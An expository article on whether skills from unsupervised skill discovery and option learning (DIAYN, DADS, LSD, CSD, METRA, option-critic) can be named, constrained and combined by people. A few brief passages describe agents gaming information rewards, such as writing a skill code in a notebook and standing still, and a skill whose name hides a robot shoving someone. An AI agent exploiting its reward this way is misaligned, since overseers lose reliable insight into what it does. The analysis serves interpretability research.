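# Interpretability of skills found by unsupervised skill discovery and option learning

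## What are skills, options and latent actions?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Usually a designer lists the actions the agent may take, and the agent learns when to take each one. Some agents also learn longer behaviours, such as ways of walking, turning or falling over, that they can reuse in later tasks. In unsupervised skill discovery, the agent trains without a task and learns behaviours that differ recognisably from one another. In option learning, it learns useful sub-behaviours while pursuing a reward. Both methods identify each behaviour only by a number or vector, with no description of what it does. Interpretability researchers study whether a person can find out what each behaviour is, and whether knowing this helps in controlling the agent. Models that learn from video have the same problem, because they represent the actions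 behind the pictures with numbered codes.

### A two-legged walker

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a widely used test environment, simulates a robot with seven body parts: a torso, and two legs that each have a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. It moves in a flat vertical plane, so it can go forwards or backwards but never sideways. At every step the agent receives the robot's state as 17 numbers, eight for the positions and angles of the body parts and nine for their velocities. (By default the distance along the track is missing from the list, so the agent cannot tell how far it has walked.) The agent responds with an action: six numbers between −1 and 1, which set the turning forces at the six joints. After 0.008 seconds of simulated time the next state arrives, together with a reward:

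reward = 1 + v − 0.001 × (a₁² + a₂² + … + a₆²)

Here v is the forward speed in metres per second and a₁ to a₆ are the six joint forces. The 1 is a bonus for each step on which the robot stays upright. The last term penalizes effort by at most 0.006 a step, so the reward depends almost entirely on speed and balance. The run ends if the robot falls, which in practice means that the torso leaves the height range from 0.8 to 2.0 metres or tilts more than one radian, about 57 degrees. Otherwise the run lasts 1,000 steps, or eight seconds.

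A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. For the walker it would normally be a neural network that takes in the 17 numbers and returns probabilities for the possible joint forces, written π(a | s). Training adjusts the network to raise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

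A rollout is one recorded run of a policy. A full rollout of the walker contains 17,000 state numbers and 6,000 joint forces, and someone who read them all would have little idea whether the robot walks well. Eight seconds of video would show whether it walked well in that run, but not whether it would if it started off balance.

### Skills, options and latent actions

*Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) adds a code z to the policy network's input, alongside the state. The policy becomes π(a | s, z), and the paper uses the word skill for the policy with z held at one value. The method, DIAYN, draws z at random at the start of each training episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. With z = 3 the walker might hop, and with z = 7 the same weights might make it lean back and shuffle. DIAYN uses no task reward. Instead, it rewards the agent for reaching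 states from which a second network can guess z. A code can be an integer from a short list, as in DIAYN, or a vector of continuous numbers. Some methods with continuous codes arrange for nearby vectors to produce similar behaviour.

The older idea of an option has more structure. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option by three parts, ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the set of states in which the option may start, π is the policy it follows, and β(s) is the probability that it stops on reaching state s. For example, the policy of an open-the-door option reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. The option stops when the door is open, and it can start only in states where there is a door. Another example is a mobile robot's option for docking with its battery charger, which can start only when the charger is in sight and stops when the robot has docked or lost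 sight of the charger. An ordinary action is also an option, one that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose between single actions and long behaviours in the same way.

A meta-controller is a higher-level policy that chooses which skill or option to run. A DIAYN skill has no start set or stopping rule, so when Eysenbach and colleagues add a meta-controller to DIAYN, they run each skill for a fixed number of steps. The meta-controller picks a new skill every 10 steps for a simulated cheetah that must clear hurdles, and every 100 steps for a simulated ant that must visit a series of waypoints. Many option methods also allow a start in any state and stop after a fixed number of steps, according to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, the study of agents that decide at several time scales.

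Klissarov and colleagues note that authors mostly use "skill" informally for any behaviour that extends over time, and sometimes for the code itself. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques*, count at least five senses, from a policy that takes a code as input to a robot motion sold in an online shop. In their comparison, humans cannot inspect DIAYN-style skills or compose them like symbols, and only skills that are executable programs are inspectable, adaptable and composable all at once.

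A latent action is a code that a model infers from two video frames to represent whatever changed the first into the second. Researchers want such codes because the actions behind a video are often unobserved (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*).

### Where a name comes from

In the Farama Foundation's *Four Rooms*, a small maze game, the agent has seven actions, numbered 0 to 6. The documentation lists 0 as "Turn left", 1 as "Turn right" and 2 as "Move forward", and marks the other four as unused. A programmer fixed these meanings before any agent trained, so action 0 turns the agent left however well it plays. The walker's joint forces are named in the same way, with action 0 listed in its documentation as the force on one thigh.

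Nobody can write such a table for a skill network in advance, because code 7 means whatever the trained weights do when the extra input is 7. Swapping 7 and 3 throughout the system would give the agent the same repertoire under different numbers, and further training might change the behaviour that 7 produces. A person has to run the agent with a code and watch to learn what that code does.

Eysenbach and colleagues did so, and found that the cheetah had skills for running forwards and backwards at various speeds, for flips and for falling over. The ant could jump and could walk along many kinds of curve, though none of its skills walked in a straight line. A one-legged hopper balanced, hopped and dived. People who watched the skills supplied words like "flip" and "dive", which played no part in training. A code doesn't have to correspond to any word. Eysenbach and colleagues note that two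 skills can be distinguishable because they visit slightly different states, without differing in any way that a person would care about. They encourage random action during training partly to push the skills further apart. Two codes that produce the same walk with slightly different leans of the torso would still count as distinct skills under the definition.

Whether an option's purpose is clear depends on who chose its objective. Klissarov and colleagues describe a robot that acquires an option for grasping. The option's own reward is positive when the robot holds the object, and the option stops once the robot has a grip. Anybody who reads that reward knows what the option is for, even if the robot performs it clumsily. The purpose is also clear when the code is itself a goal to reach or an English sentence. But when an algorithm extracts a fixed number of options from the task reward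 alone, the label "option 2" is as uninformative as "code 7". For codes that a network infers from behaviour, Klissarov and colleagues say only that the inference makes them separable.

Latent actions seem easier to interpret, because a person can try them out one frame at a time. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, trained a model on 30,000 hours of video of platform games, without any record of what the players pressed, and let a user steer newly generated scenes by choosing one of eight codes. They acknowledge that it is unclear at first what each code will do, but report that each code kept its meaning across different inputs, and they compare learning the codes to learning the buttons on a new controller. The comparison depends on that consistency, since no single name would fit a button that makes a character jump in one game and duck in the next. *Olaf-World* (2026) argues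 that learning latent actions from isolated clips does not by itself keep their meaning the same across environments, and proposes a remedy.

### The hope behind hierarchy

The walker's joint forces have exact names but are far too fine-grained for a person to follow. If a meta-controller chose a skill for the walker every 100 steps, a full rollout would contain ten skill choices instead of a thousand sets of joint forces. Skills would be about the right size for a person to think about, but they have no names. Much of the interest in interpretable skills comes from the idea that skills could be both easy to follow and clearly named.

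Klissarov and colleagues illustrate the general argument with a robot finding its way through a building. The forces at its joints are hard to interpret, but people can follow a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor", and they could also give the robot corrective feedback at that level. The paper connects this with alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, arguing that understanding an agent's decisions matters more as the stakes of those decisions rise. Eysenbach and colleagues suggested a more modest version of the idea in 2018, that people might state their preferences by selecting among learned skills.

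Klissarov and colleagues hedge the claim, noting that not all hierarchical algorithms produce interpretable behaviour and that a hierarchy "could" serve as an interface for people. They support it with an illustration, not an experiment. Their table comparing families of methods by benefit has columns for exploration, transfer to new tasks and credit assignment (working out which decisions led to a result), but none for interpretability. More important, both behaviours in the robot example already have names. If discovered skills replaced them, the person overseeing the robot would see only skill numbers, such as "7, 7, 3, 12", which are shorter than a list of joint forces but no clearer.

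Even a good name for a skill can leave out something important. Klissarov and colleagues compare the trade-offs of hierarchy to those of abstraction in computer programs, which helps a reader see the broad picture but can also hide important details. For example, "go to the stairs" would be an accurate name for a robot's skill even if the robot shoved somebody aside on the way.

### Naming, constraining and combining

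A person who oversees such an agent wants to do three things with a code, one of which is to name it, meaning to give a short description of the behaviour it selects. The description should fit the rollouts the person watched, but a useful name also lets somebody who has never seen the skill predict what it will do from a new starting state. "Walks forward" is a good name for a walker's skill if the robot also walks forward after a stumble; if it does so only from a standing start, the name should include that condition. The person should also be able to find the right code for a request, such as a slow walk. Some codes will do nothing worth naming, much like the four unused actions in the maze.

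Constraining a code means keeping the behaviour it produces within limits that a person has set, for instance that the walker's torso never drops below one metre. An overseer who knows that code 7 breaks the limit can remove it from the list that the meta-controller chooses from. Alternatively, the designer can build the limit into training so that no code breaks it, which doesn't require knowing what any particular code does. Success means that rollouts stay within the limit, including rollouts from states that training did not cover, while the skills remain varied enough to be useful. Variety matters because a walker that stands motionless would stay within almost any limit and, under the reward above, would still collect about 1,000 points in a full run.

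Combining codes means building longer behaviours from them, most simply by running one after another. Sutton and colleagues define this for options as running option a until it stops, then running option b, unless a stopped in a state outside b's start set. Skills without start sets lack this check. For example, code 3 may leave the walker bent double, a posture that may never have occurred while code 7 was being trained.

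The test of whether skills combine well depends on who is combining them. For a meta-controller, the test is reward. Eysenbach and colleagues succeeded by that measure, since their cheetah learned to clear hurdles and their ant learned to reach waypoints, while methods without a hierarchy did poorly. The meta-controller learned from reward which skill number to pick in each state, so it didn't need names for the skills, and a person might not be able to interpret the sequence of numbers even when the reward is high. An overseer needs the description of a combination to follow from the descriptions of its parts, so that asking for a walk and then a hop produces a walk and then a hop without retraining the agent.

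## What does a mutual-information objective determine about a skill?

DIAYN does not specify what behavior each skill code should produce, so any meaning the codes acquire has to come from the training objective and the environment. The objective is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Most of what the codes can and cannot mean follows from how the reward is derived from mutual information.

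### From mutual information to a reward

Uncertainty here means entropy. For a code Z that takes the value z with probability p(z), the entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A choice between two equally likely codes carries log 2 = 0.693 nats of uncertainty, and a choice among 50 carries log 50 = 3.91. H(Z | S) is the uncertainty about the code that remains once somebody has seen a state the agent visited, and the mutual information is the difference:

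I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

It is zero if the states give no clue to the code, and it reaches H(Z) if any single state gives the code away.

Eysenbach and colleagues add two terms to this. They want states, and not actions, to reveal the code, because an onlooker cannot see an action that changes nothing. Their example is a robot arm gripping a cup: as long as the cup stays still, nobody can tell how hard the arm squeezes. So they subtract I(A; Z | S), the information that the action gives about the code when the state is already known. They also add H(A | S), the randomness of the actions of all the skills taken together, to encourage exploration:

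F = I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

Since I(A; Z | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, Z), the H(A | S) terms cancel:

F = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

Two of the three remaining terms are easy to handle. H(Z) is largest when all codes are equally likely, so Eysenbach and colleagues fix p(z) as uniform. H(A | S, Z) is the randomness of each skill's actions. Soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm they use, already rewards agents for acting randomly, and they weight that bonus by 0.1.

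H(Z | S) is harder, because it depends on p(z | s), the true probability that code z was in use given that the agent is in state s. Working that out would mean summing over everything that every skill might do. A discriminator, q(z | s), takes its place. This is a network that trains on visited states to guess the code behind them. The average of log q(z | s) can never exceed the average of log p(z | s), and the gap between them is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is never negative. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the same step for a network that guesses which action took the agent from one state to the next. The logarithm of p splits into log q plus log (p/q), and the second part averages to the divergence. For skills this gives

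F ≥ H(A | S, Z) + average of [log q(z | s) − log p(z)]

and a better discriminator brings the right-hand side closer to F. The expression in brackets is what the agent receives at every step in place of a task reward:

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

With 50 codes, p(z) is 0.02. A state earns zero reward if the discriminator gives the true code a probability of 0.02, which is chance level, and the maximum of 3.91 if the discriminator is certain of the true code. A probability of one half already earns 3.22, so an agent gets most of the available reward for being roughly recognisable, and further certainty adds little.

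The term log p(z) is the same for every code and looks removable. But log q(z | s) is never above zero, so without the extra term an agent would do best to end the episode as soon as it could, for example by falling over. With it, the reward stays non-negative whenever the discriminator does at least as well as chance. (For tasks where finishing early is desirable, such as driving a car up a hill, Eysenbach and colleagues suggest dropping it.)

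Training then alternates between running the agent for an episode, in which it collects the reward r, and updating the discriminator on the states the agent visited. The two networks share an objective, so DIAYN avoids many of the instabilities of adversarial training.

The fixed prior was a reaction to Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC; Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), which judged a skill by its final state alone and learned p(z) along with the skills. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the best learned prior makes p(z) proportional to exp(average of log q(z | s)), so it favours codes that are easier to recognise. Suppose there are two codes, and the discriminator typically gives one a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3. The learned prior would then draw them 75% and 25% of the time. The first code gets three times as much practice, becomes even easier to recognise, and is drawn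 still more often. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, Robert Merton's term for accumulating advantage.

"Diversity Is All You Need" measures the effective number of skills as e to the power H(Z), which is 50 when 50 codes are equally likely. Learning the prior p(z) reduced this number by a factor of about ten on a simulated cheetah and two simpler control tasks. The paper's version of VIC was DIAYN with a learned p(z). This isolates the effect of the prior well, but it differs noticeably from the original VIC, and the comparison was with the paper's own method, DIAYN.

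### Two skills on a 4×4 grid

A grid small enough to work by hand shows what the mutual-information term does not determine. Eysenbach and colleagues analyse an N×N grid, and here N is 4, which gives 16 cells. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. There are two codes, each with probability ½. To keep the sums simple, the calculation counts only where each skill settles.

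Very different pairs of skills can have the same mutual information. Suppose code 1 makes the agent wander forever in the bottom half of the grid and code 2 makes it wander in the top half. The cell always identifies the code, so H(Z | S) is zero and the mutual information is log 2 = 0.693 nats. The score is the same if code 1 sends the agent to the bottom-left corner and code 2 sends it to the top-right corner, where it stays, pushing against the wall. It is also the same if both codes send the agent to the bottom wall, code 1 to the second cell along and code 2 to the third, where it stands pushing downwards, even though the two skills are then one cell apart and neither does anything. Swapping the numbers 1 and 2 doesn't change the score in any of these cases.

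Only overlap between skills lowers the score. If code 1 wanders evenly over the bottom three rows and code 2 over the top three, both spend two thirds of their time in the middle two rows. Those shared cells add nothing to the score, so it falls to a third of log 2, or 0.231. Two skills that each cover twelve cells therefore score a third as much as two skills that stand still in neighboring cells against a wall.

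A high mutual-information score guarantees that an observer could learn to tell the skills apart. It does not determine which skill gets which number, how different the skills are, or whether they do anything.

DIAYN's bonus for random actions breaks the tie. A skill that stays in the cell on the bottom wall can only move down, so its action entropy is zero. A skill that stays in a corner can choose between two moves, which gives an entropy of log 2 = 0.69 nats. A skill that wanders within its half of the grid has three or four moves available in every cell and an entropy of about 1.2 nats. With the bonus weighted at 0.1, the full objective is 0.69 for the neighbouring cells, 0.76 for the corners and 0.82 for the halves. The bonus therefore favours skills that leave the agent more choice of moves. But a split into left and right halves scores exactly as well as a split into top and bottom,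 so even the full objective does not determine which two skills an agent will learn.

In some environments the bonus puts the boundary between skills where a person would. An agent near the edge of its territory has to give up some moves to stay inside, so the objective favours divisions with short borders, and Eysenbach and colleagues note that the shortest borders are often bottlenecks. If a narrow doorway joins two rooms, the best pair of skills has one in each room, and a person could fairly call them "stay in this room" and "stay in that one" because the bottleneck happens to lie between the rooms.

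The bonus weight of 0.1 was a compromise. In a simple task of steering a point around a box, Eysenbach and colleagues found that a small bonus gave skills that travelled far in different directions but missed large parts of the box. The skills covered more of the box with a larger bonus, but became hard to tell apart when it was raised further.

Belikov describes a more general way to earn information rewards without doing anything useful. An agent rewarded for predictable control over its surroundings may end up flipping a switch with many settings or writing random symbols in a notebook, and Belikov argues that similar traps exist for every reward in this family. The trap applies to skills too. If the grid contained a notebook, an agent that wrote its skill's code on the page and then stood still would collect the maximum reward for the rest of the episode.

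### What DIAYN found

On simulated robots, DIAYN produced skills that included flips, falls and dives. Eysenbach and colleagues scored every skill afterwards on the benchmark reward, which the agent had never received. On the cheetah, the skills that ran in place, flopped on their noses or did backflips all got about −100. Skills that ran forwards scored much higher, and skills that ran backwards much lower. The discriminator could distinguish a face-plant from a backflip, which the task reward could not, and it did not rank either below running, so it is less surprising that DIAYN learned such skills.

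On the one-legged hopper, some skills hopped or stood for the whole episode and scored at least 1,000, the bottom of the range that standard algorithms reach when they train directly on the task reward. Some dived backwards or hopped aggressively and scored between 100 and 1,000, and others fell immediately. On the ant, an untrained skill that does nothing scores near 1,000 because the benchmark gives a bonus for staying upright, and no learned skill scored higher. Besides walking in curves, the ant learned to flip onto its back and to rotate in place. Eysenbach and colleagues attributed its low scores to skills that ran in different patterns to be distinguishable. An arc distinguishes a skill as well as a straight line does, and there are many more arcs, which may be why none of the ant's skills walked straight.

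DIAYN also learned to balance a pole on a cart. With several codes, the policy balanced it at different points on the track, and with others, the cart rocked back and forth with different widths and rhythms. Most people would call all of these "balancing".

Eysenbach and colleagues report that the random seed has no noticeable effect on the skills learned. Their comparison over five seeds measured how the spread of task rewards widens during training, which can match from seed to seed even if no individual skill does. Elsewhere in the paper, they use skills from a different seed as examples of behaviour that the current agent doesn't already have. The evidence suggests that different seeds produce sets of skills with a similar range, but not that a given code will correspond to the same skill in each set.

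The discriminator does provide one thing that helps with reading the codes, which is a way to look one up. Given a recording of some behaviour, it can return the code most likely to have produced those states:

ẑ = the z that maximises q(z | s₁) × q(z | s₂) × … × q(z | s_N)

On the cheetah, this procedure found skills that matched demonstrations of standing upright, flipping and face-planting, but it failed on a handstand. In 600 further tests, skills matched the demonstrations more closely when the discriminator gave the chosen code a higher score. So someone can use a demonstration to find a skill's code without having a word for the skill. The procedure returns a code even when no skill resembles the demonstration, and a low score is the only sign that this has happened.

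### Skills that are easy to predict

DIAYN's discriminator receives one state at a time, so DIAYN's mutual information does not depend on the order in which the agent visits states. For example, if code 1 circles a block of four cells in the grid clockwise and code 2 circles it anticlockwise, both skills spend a quarter of their time in each cell. The current cell then gives no information about the code, so the mutual information is zero, although an observer would see the difference immediately.

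Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, proposed a method, DADS, that looks at movements instead. It maximises the information that the code and the next state s′ give about each other when the current state s is known:

I(s′; z | s) = H(s′ | s) − H(s′ | s, z)

The circling skills now score log 2, because each cell has two possible next cells and the code determines which one follows. The first term is large when the skills together produce many different movements. The second is small when knowing the code makes it easy to predict the next state, so the objective favours skills with predictable outcomes.

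The true probabilities are unknown here as well, and DADS learns a model of them, q(s′ | s, z), which its designers call skill-dynamics. The agent's reward is

r = log [ q(s′ | s, z) ÷ average over random codes z₁…z_L of q(s′ | s, z_i) ]

If the model assigns the step a probability of 0.9 under the current code and 0.1 on average under others, the reward is log 9 = 2.20. For an erratic skill whose steps have a probability of 0.2 under its own code and the same average of 0.1 under others, the reward is log 2 = 0.69.

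Skills can still end up parked against a wall. Under the exact objective, two skills parked in different cells score zero, since the current cell already reveals the code and the next cell adds no information. But the reward compares skill 1's step with the model's prediction for skill 2 in the same cell, which skill 2 may never have visited. If the model predicts that skill 2 would move away, skill 1 is rewarded for standing still.

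Unlike DIAYN, DADS learns a model, called skill-dynamics, that can help a person interpret a code by predicting what the skill will do from a new state. It predicts only one step at a time, in numbers rather than words, and should be least reliable in states that the skill rarely visited in training. Sharma and colleagues wanted a model that a planning algorithm could use to string skills together, and numerical predictions are enough for that purpose.

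### Putting a distance into the objective

DIAYN's objective gives the maximum score to neighbouring skills as long as they don't overlap, and DADS's objective doesn't reward distance either. In *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the fact that mutual information does not change when the states are relabelled one for one, so I(S; Z) = I(f(S); Z) for any invertible f. In the grid, shuffling the 16 cells so that the two far corners were side by side would leave the score at 0.693. Mutual information therefore cannot depend on how far the agent travels. Park and colleagues say that agents trained on it often learn "static" skills, which cover little ground.

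Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), an earlier method with the same first author, rewards travel directly. It learns a map φ from states to points in the space of codes, and pays the agent for moving, on that map, in the direction of its code:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, with ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for every pair of states

The constraint stops φ from inflating distances, so the agent can move far in φ only by moving far in the environment. Over a rollout, the rewards add up to (φ(last state) − φ(first state)) · z because the intermediate terms cancel. With two codes, +1 and −1, and a shared starting point, the two skills' totals add up to the difference between φ at their end points, which is at most the distance between those points. This limit is 1 for the neighbouring cells and √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24 for the opposite corners, so the two pairs no longer tie and the corners score higher.

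Euclidean (straight-line) distance weights every number in the state equally, so maximizing it favours whatever moves furthest in the units the designer chose for the state. Park and colleagues tested LSD on a simulated robot arm that can push an object across a table. The skills LSD learned moved the gripper around but not the object, since moving the arm was enough to cover a large distance. DIAYN's skills didn't move the object either.

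Park and colleagues observe that any non-negative function d(x, y) can replace ‖x − y‖ in the constraint, even one that breaks the usual rules for distances. Their own method, Controllability-aware Skill Discovery (CSD), fits a model to the steps that the current skills take, with an expected next state μ(s) and a spread Σ(s), and uses

d(s, s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s))

The measure CSD uses is large when a step is unusual for the agent as it currently behaves. Suppose that in a typical step the gripper's position varies by 2 centimetres and the object's by 0.1. An extra centimetre of movement then counts (1 ÷ 2)² = 0.25 for the gripper and (1 ÷ 0.1)² = 100 for the object. CSD learned to push the object in various directions without anyone specifying that the object mattered. The measure shifts during training, because a movement the agent has mastered is no longer unusual and so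 earns less reward. CSD therefore favours whatever is currently hard for the agent. That often includes things people care about, such as moving objects, but a clumsy accident can also be rare enough to score highly.

METRA (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2024) measures distance in time. In the general form above, d(x, y) becomes the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, which is 1 for the neighbouring cells and 6 for the corners. Unlike Euclidean distance, this measure takes obstacles into account. If a wall with a gap only in the top row separated the neighbouring cells, getting from one to the other would take 7 steps, so they would count as farther apart than the corners. METRA therefore favours skills that end in states many steps apart, and its measure does not depend on the units of the state.

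The table puts the three pairs of skills side by side. For the halves, the distances are those between the skills' average positions.

| Where the two skills settle | Mutual information (nats) | With DIAYN's action bonus | Straight-line distance | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom halves | 0.693 | 0.82 | 2 | 2 |
| Opposite corners | 0.693 | 0.76 | 4.24 | 6 |
| Neighbouring cells on a wall | 0.693 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |

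DIAYN's full objective ranks the halves first, while both distances rank the corners first, and the grid alone doesn't determine which ranking is correct. *VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) makes this choice explicit. It scores a set of n skills by filling a table K with the similarity of every pair, where identical skills get 1 and less similar skills get less. The score is e raised to the entropy of the eigenvalues of K/n, which gives an effective number of different skills between 1 and n. With similarity measured by overlap, eight untrained skills scored 2.6 and eight skills trained for mutual information scored 7.6. By overlap alone, all three pairs in the grid would score the maximum of 2. If similarity were instead e^(−distance), the corners would still score 2.00, but the neighbouring cells would score 1.87.

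Lintunen also used the score as a reward, with three different measures of similarity, on the same small two-dimensional toy task. One measure spread eight skills in different directions around the centre, another pushed them away from each other, and a third made them differ in how widely they roamed. Lintunen did not test whether the skills were useful, but the results illustrate that "diverse" has no definite meaning until somebody picks a measure. A designer can make a similar choice by giving the discriminator only certain features, as Eysenbach and colleagues did in one experiment with the ant's centre of mass.

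### What the theorems guarantee

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) represents each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. In an environment with three states, every policy is a point in a triangle. The points that policies can achieve form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one optimal policy is at a corner of this polytope.

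The mutual information between states and skills equals the average KL divergence of each skill's state distribution from the overall average. Maximising it selects policies whose state distributions are furthest from that average. These also lie at corners of the set of achievable state distributions, so every selected skill is optimal for some reward. All selected skills must be equally far from the average. In an environment with |S| states, at most |S| skills can meet this condition, unless a larger set of corners happens to be equally far away. In one three-state example, the optimum contains only two distinct skills.

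The set of skills is also incomplete. A polytope can have up to |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions. For the grid, that is up to 4¹⁶ corners, about 4.3 billion, but there are at most 16 skills. So most rewards could have a best policy that is not among the learned skills, and asking for more codes would only produce duplicates.

These results assume a finite set of states, exact optimisation, skills that share no network weights, and a learned distribution over skills. DIAYN meets few of these conditions because it uses a fixed prior and a single shared network, and Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine leave open how closely practical systems follow the theory. Their theory does suggest that dropping skills, as VIC does when it collapses, is part of optimising the objective with a learned prior, since almost every policy has probability zero at the idealised optimum.

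The theorem establishes only that a skill is optimal for some reward, which isn't enough to name the skill by its purpose. The grid skill that parks in the second cell of the bottom wall is optimal for a reward given for standing there, but it is equally optimal for any other reward that is highest in that cell, however that reward ranks the remaining fifteen. A skill that makes the cheetah fall on its face is also optimal for some reward. Picking the reward that a person would recognise takes information that the objective doesn't contain.

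*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) proves an identifiability result for Contrastive Successor Features (CSF). A learned quantity is identifiable if the data and the objective determine it, up to stated transformations. In CSF, each skill's code z is a vector of length one, drawn uniformly from all directions. An encoder φ maps each observation o, which may be an image, to a vector of features. When the agent moves from o to o′, its reward is (φ(o′) − φ(o)) · z, the same form as LSD's. Contrastive training teaches the encoder to make each step fit the code that produced it better than it fits other codes.

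Under their assumptions the learned features satisfy φ(o) = A s, where s is the true state and A is one fixed matrix. The encoder has then recovered the true state up to a linear transformation. It might stretch, rotate or mix the true quantities, but it cannot bend them or lose any. The proof needs the following conditions:

- There are enough arrows to span all the dimensions of the state.
- Each step changes the true state by an amount of length one, in a direction that clusters around the arrow z in a particular bell-like pattern, and over all skills together the directions are evenly spread.
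- Each change of state belongs to one skill only.
- The observation is a continuous function of the state, and different states never look the same.
- Training finds the best possible solution, with a network flexible enough to express it.

The condition on steps is demanding, since an agent violates it by standing still or changing speed. Reizinger and colleagues cite earlier measurements of CSF's learned features as support, but the assumption concerns the true states. They also tested the conclusion in simulation, where the true states are available, by fitting a linear map between the features and the states. The match was strong for a cheetah, an ant and a four-legged robot when the encoder received the state, and for the four-legged robot when the encoder received only images. The fit was more moderate for the changes between successive images. Training the ant with a small fixed set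 of arrows made the match worse, as the theory predicts. Reizinger and colleagues say that further research must establish whether similar results hold in a broader range of environments.

A skill that acts completely at random provably cannot be diverse, because its actions no longer depend on the skill code. The proof covers only this extreme case, but DIAYN's experiments with the size of the action bonus suggest a similar effect.

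Recovering the state up to a linear map A is not enough to name a skill, because the theorem does not determine A. For example, a walker's true state might consist of its position x and torso tilt t, and training might produce the features 0.6x + 0.8t and −0.8x + 0.6t. These features contain everything about the state, but the meaning of the arrow (1, 0) is still ambiguous. It corresponds to an increase in the first feature, which the walker can achieve by moving forward, leaning, or both. Another run might mix x and t in different proportions, which would change what the same arrow means. Someone who knew the true position and tilt in two linearly independent states could solve for A and read the arrow as "go forward and lean". Reizinger and colleagues could fit their map because a simulator gave them the true states, but on a real robot a person would have to measure and label some.

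## Do options learned from reward correspond to subtasks?

A mutual-information objective doesn't specify a task, so a person can't use it to work out what a skill is for. Options learned from a task reward look more promising because the reward defines a goal. If an agent earns reward for leaving a building, one option might handle the stairs and another the front door, and a person could name each option after its part of the task.

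### How option-critic learns

Most early methods for finding options first looked for subgoals (useful states), then trained one policy to reach each of them. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) skips the search for subgoals. Given only the number of options and the task reward, its method trains a policy and a stopping rule for each option, along with the meta-controller that picks a new option whenever the current one stops. Every option can start in any state, so the method doesn't use the start sets in the definition of an option.

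The algorithm estimates three returns. Q(s, o) is the return to expect in state s while option o is running, Q(s, o, a) is the same with a as the next action, and V(s) is the return to expect if the meta-controller chooses an option afresh in s. After each step from s to s′, it makes two changes:

θ ← θ + α × Q(s, o, a) × ∂ log π(a | s, o)/∂θ

w ← w − α × [Q(s′, o) − V(s′)] × ∂β(s′, o)/∂w

Here θ are the weights of the option policies, w are the weights of the stopping rules, and α is a small step size. The first line makes an action more likely when a high return tends to follow it. The bracketed term in the second line is the option's advantage, the expected return from continuing the option minus the expected return from choosing again. This line lowers the probability β of stopping in s′ when the advantage is positive and raises it when the advantage is negative.

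Suppose that in some state option 1 has a value of 10, option 2 has a value of 6, and the meta-controller picks each half the time. The state's value V is then 8. Option 1 has an advantage of 2, so it becomes less likely to stop there, while option 2 has an advantage of −2, so it becomes more likely to stop. Both updates depend on the return for the whole task rather than for any part of it, so if an option comes to match a subtask, that is a by-product.

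Bacon and colleagues found some signs that learning options from reward can produce subtasks as a by-product. They trained agents in a maze of four rooms joined by doorways, with a reward only at the goal, and then moved the goal. Agents with options recovered faster than agents without. The options were also more likely to stop near doorways, although the algorithm was given no information that doorways mattered. In a pinball game, one of four options regularly took over near the target. In the Atari submarine game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one to move up and the other to move down. Bacon and colleagues describe this solution as easy to interpret and note that an earlier method based on graph partitioning had found similar options in the same game. The names "up" and "down" accurately describe the movements but don't explain their purpose.

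### Two collapses and four remedies

In the example above, the meta-controller soon learns to prefer option 1. Once it always picks option 1 in that state, V is 10, so option 1 has an advantage of zero and option 2 has an advantage of −4. V now equals the value of the best option, so no option can have a positive advantage and the updates can only raise stopping probabilities. Because the best option varies from state to state and the estimates fluctuate, every option drifts towards stopping immediately. Bacon and colleagues saw their options get shorter during training and explained that single actions are enough, in theory, to solve any task of this kind. They added 0.01 to the advantage to make the options last longer.

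*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) justifies this correction by the computation needed to choose an option. It penalizes the agent by η for each switch, so the advantage in the stopping update becomes Q(s′, o) − V(s′) + η. Longer options spread the penalty over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at every step, the average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, this is about 0.11η, compared with η for an option that always stops after one step. Without the penalty, the stopping probability in the paper's Atari experiments quickly rose to 100%.

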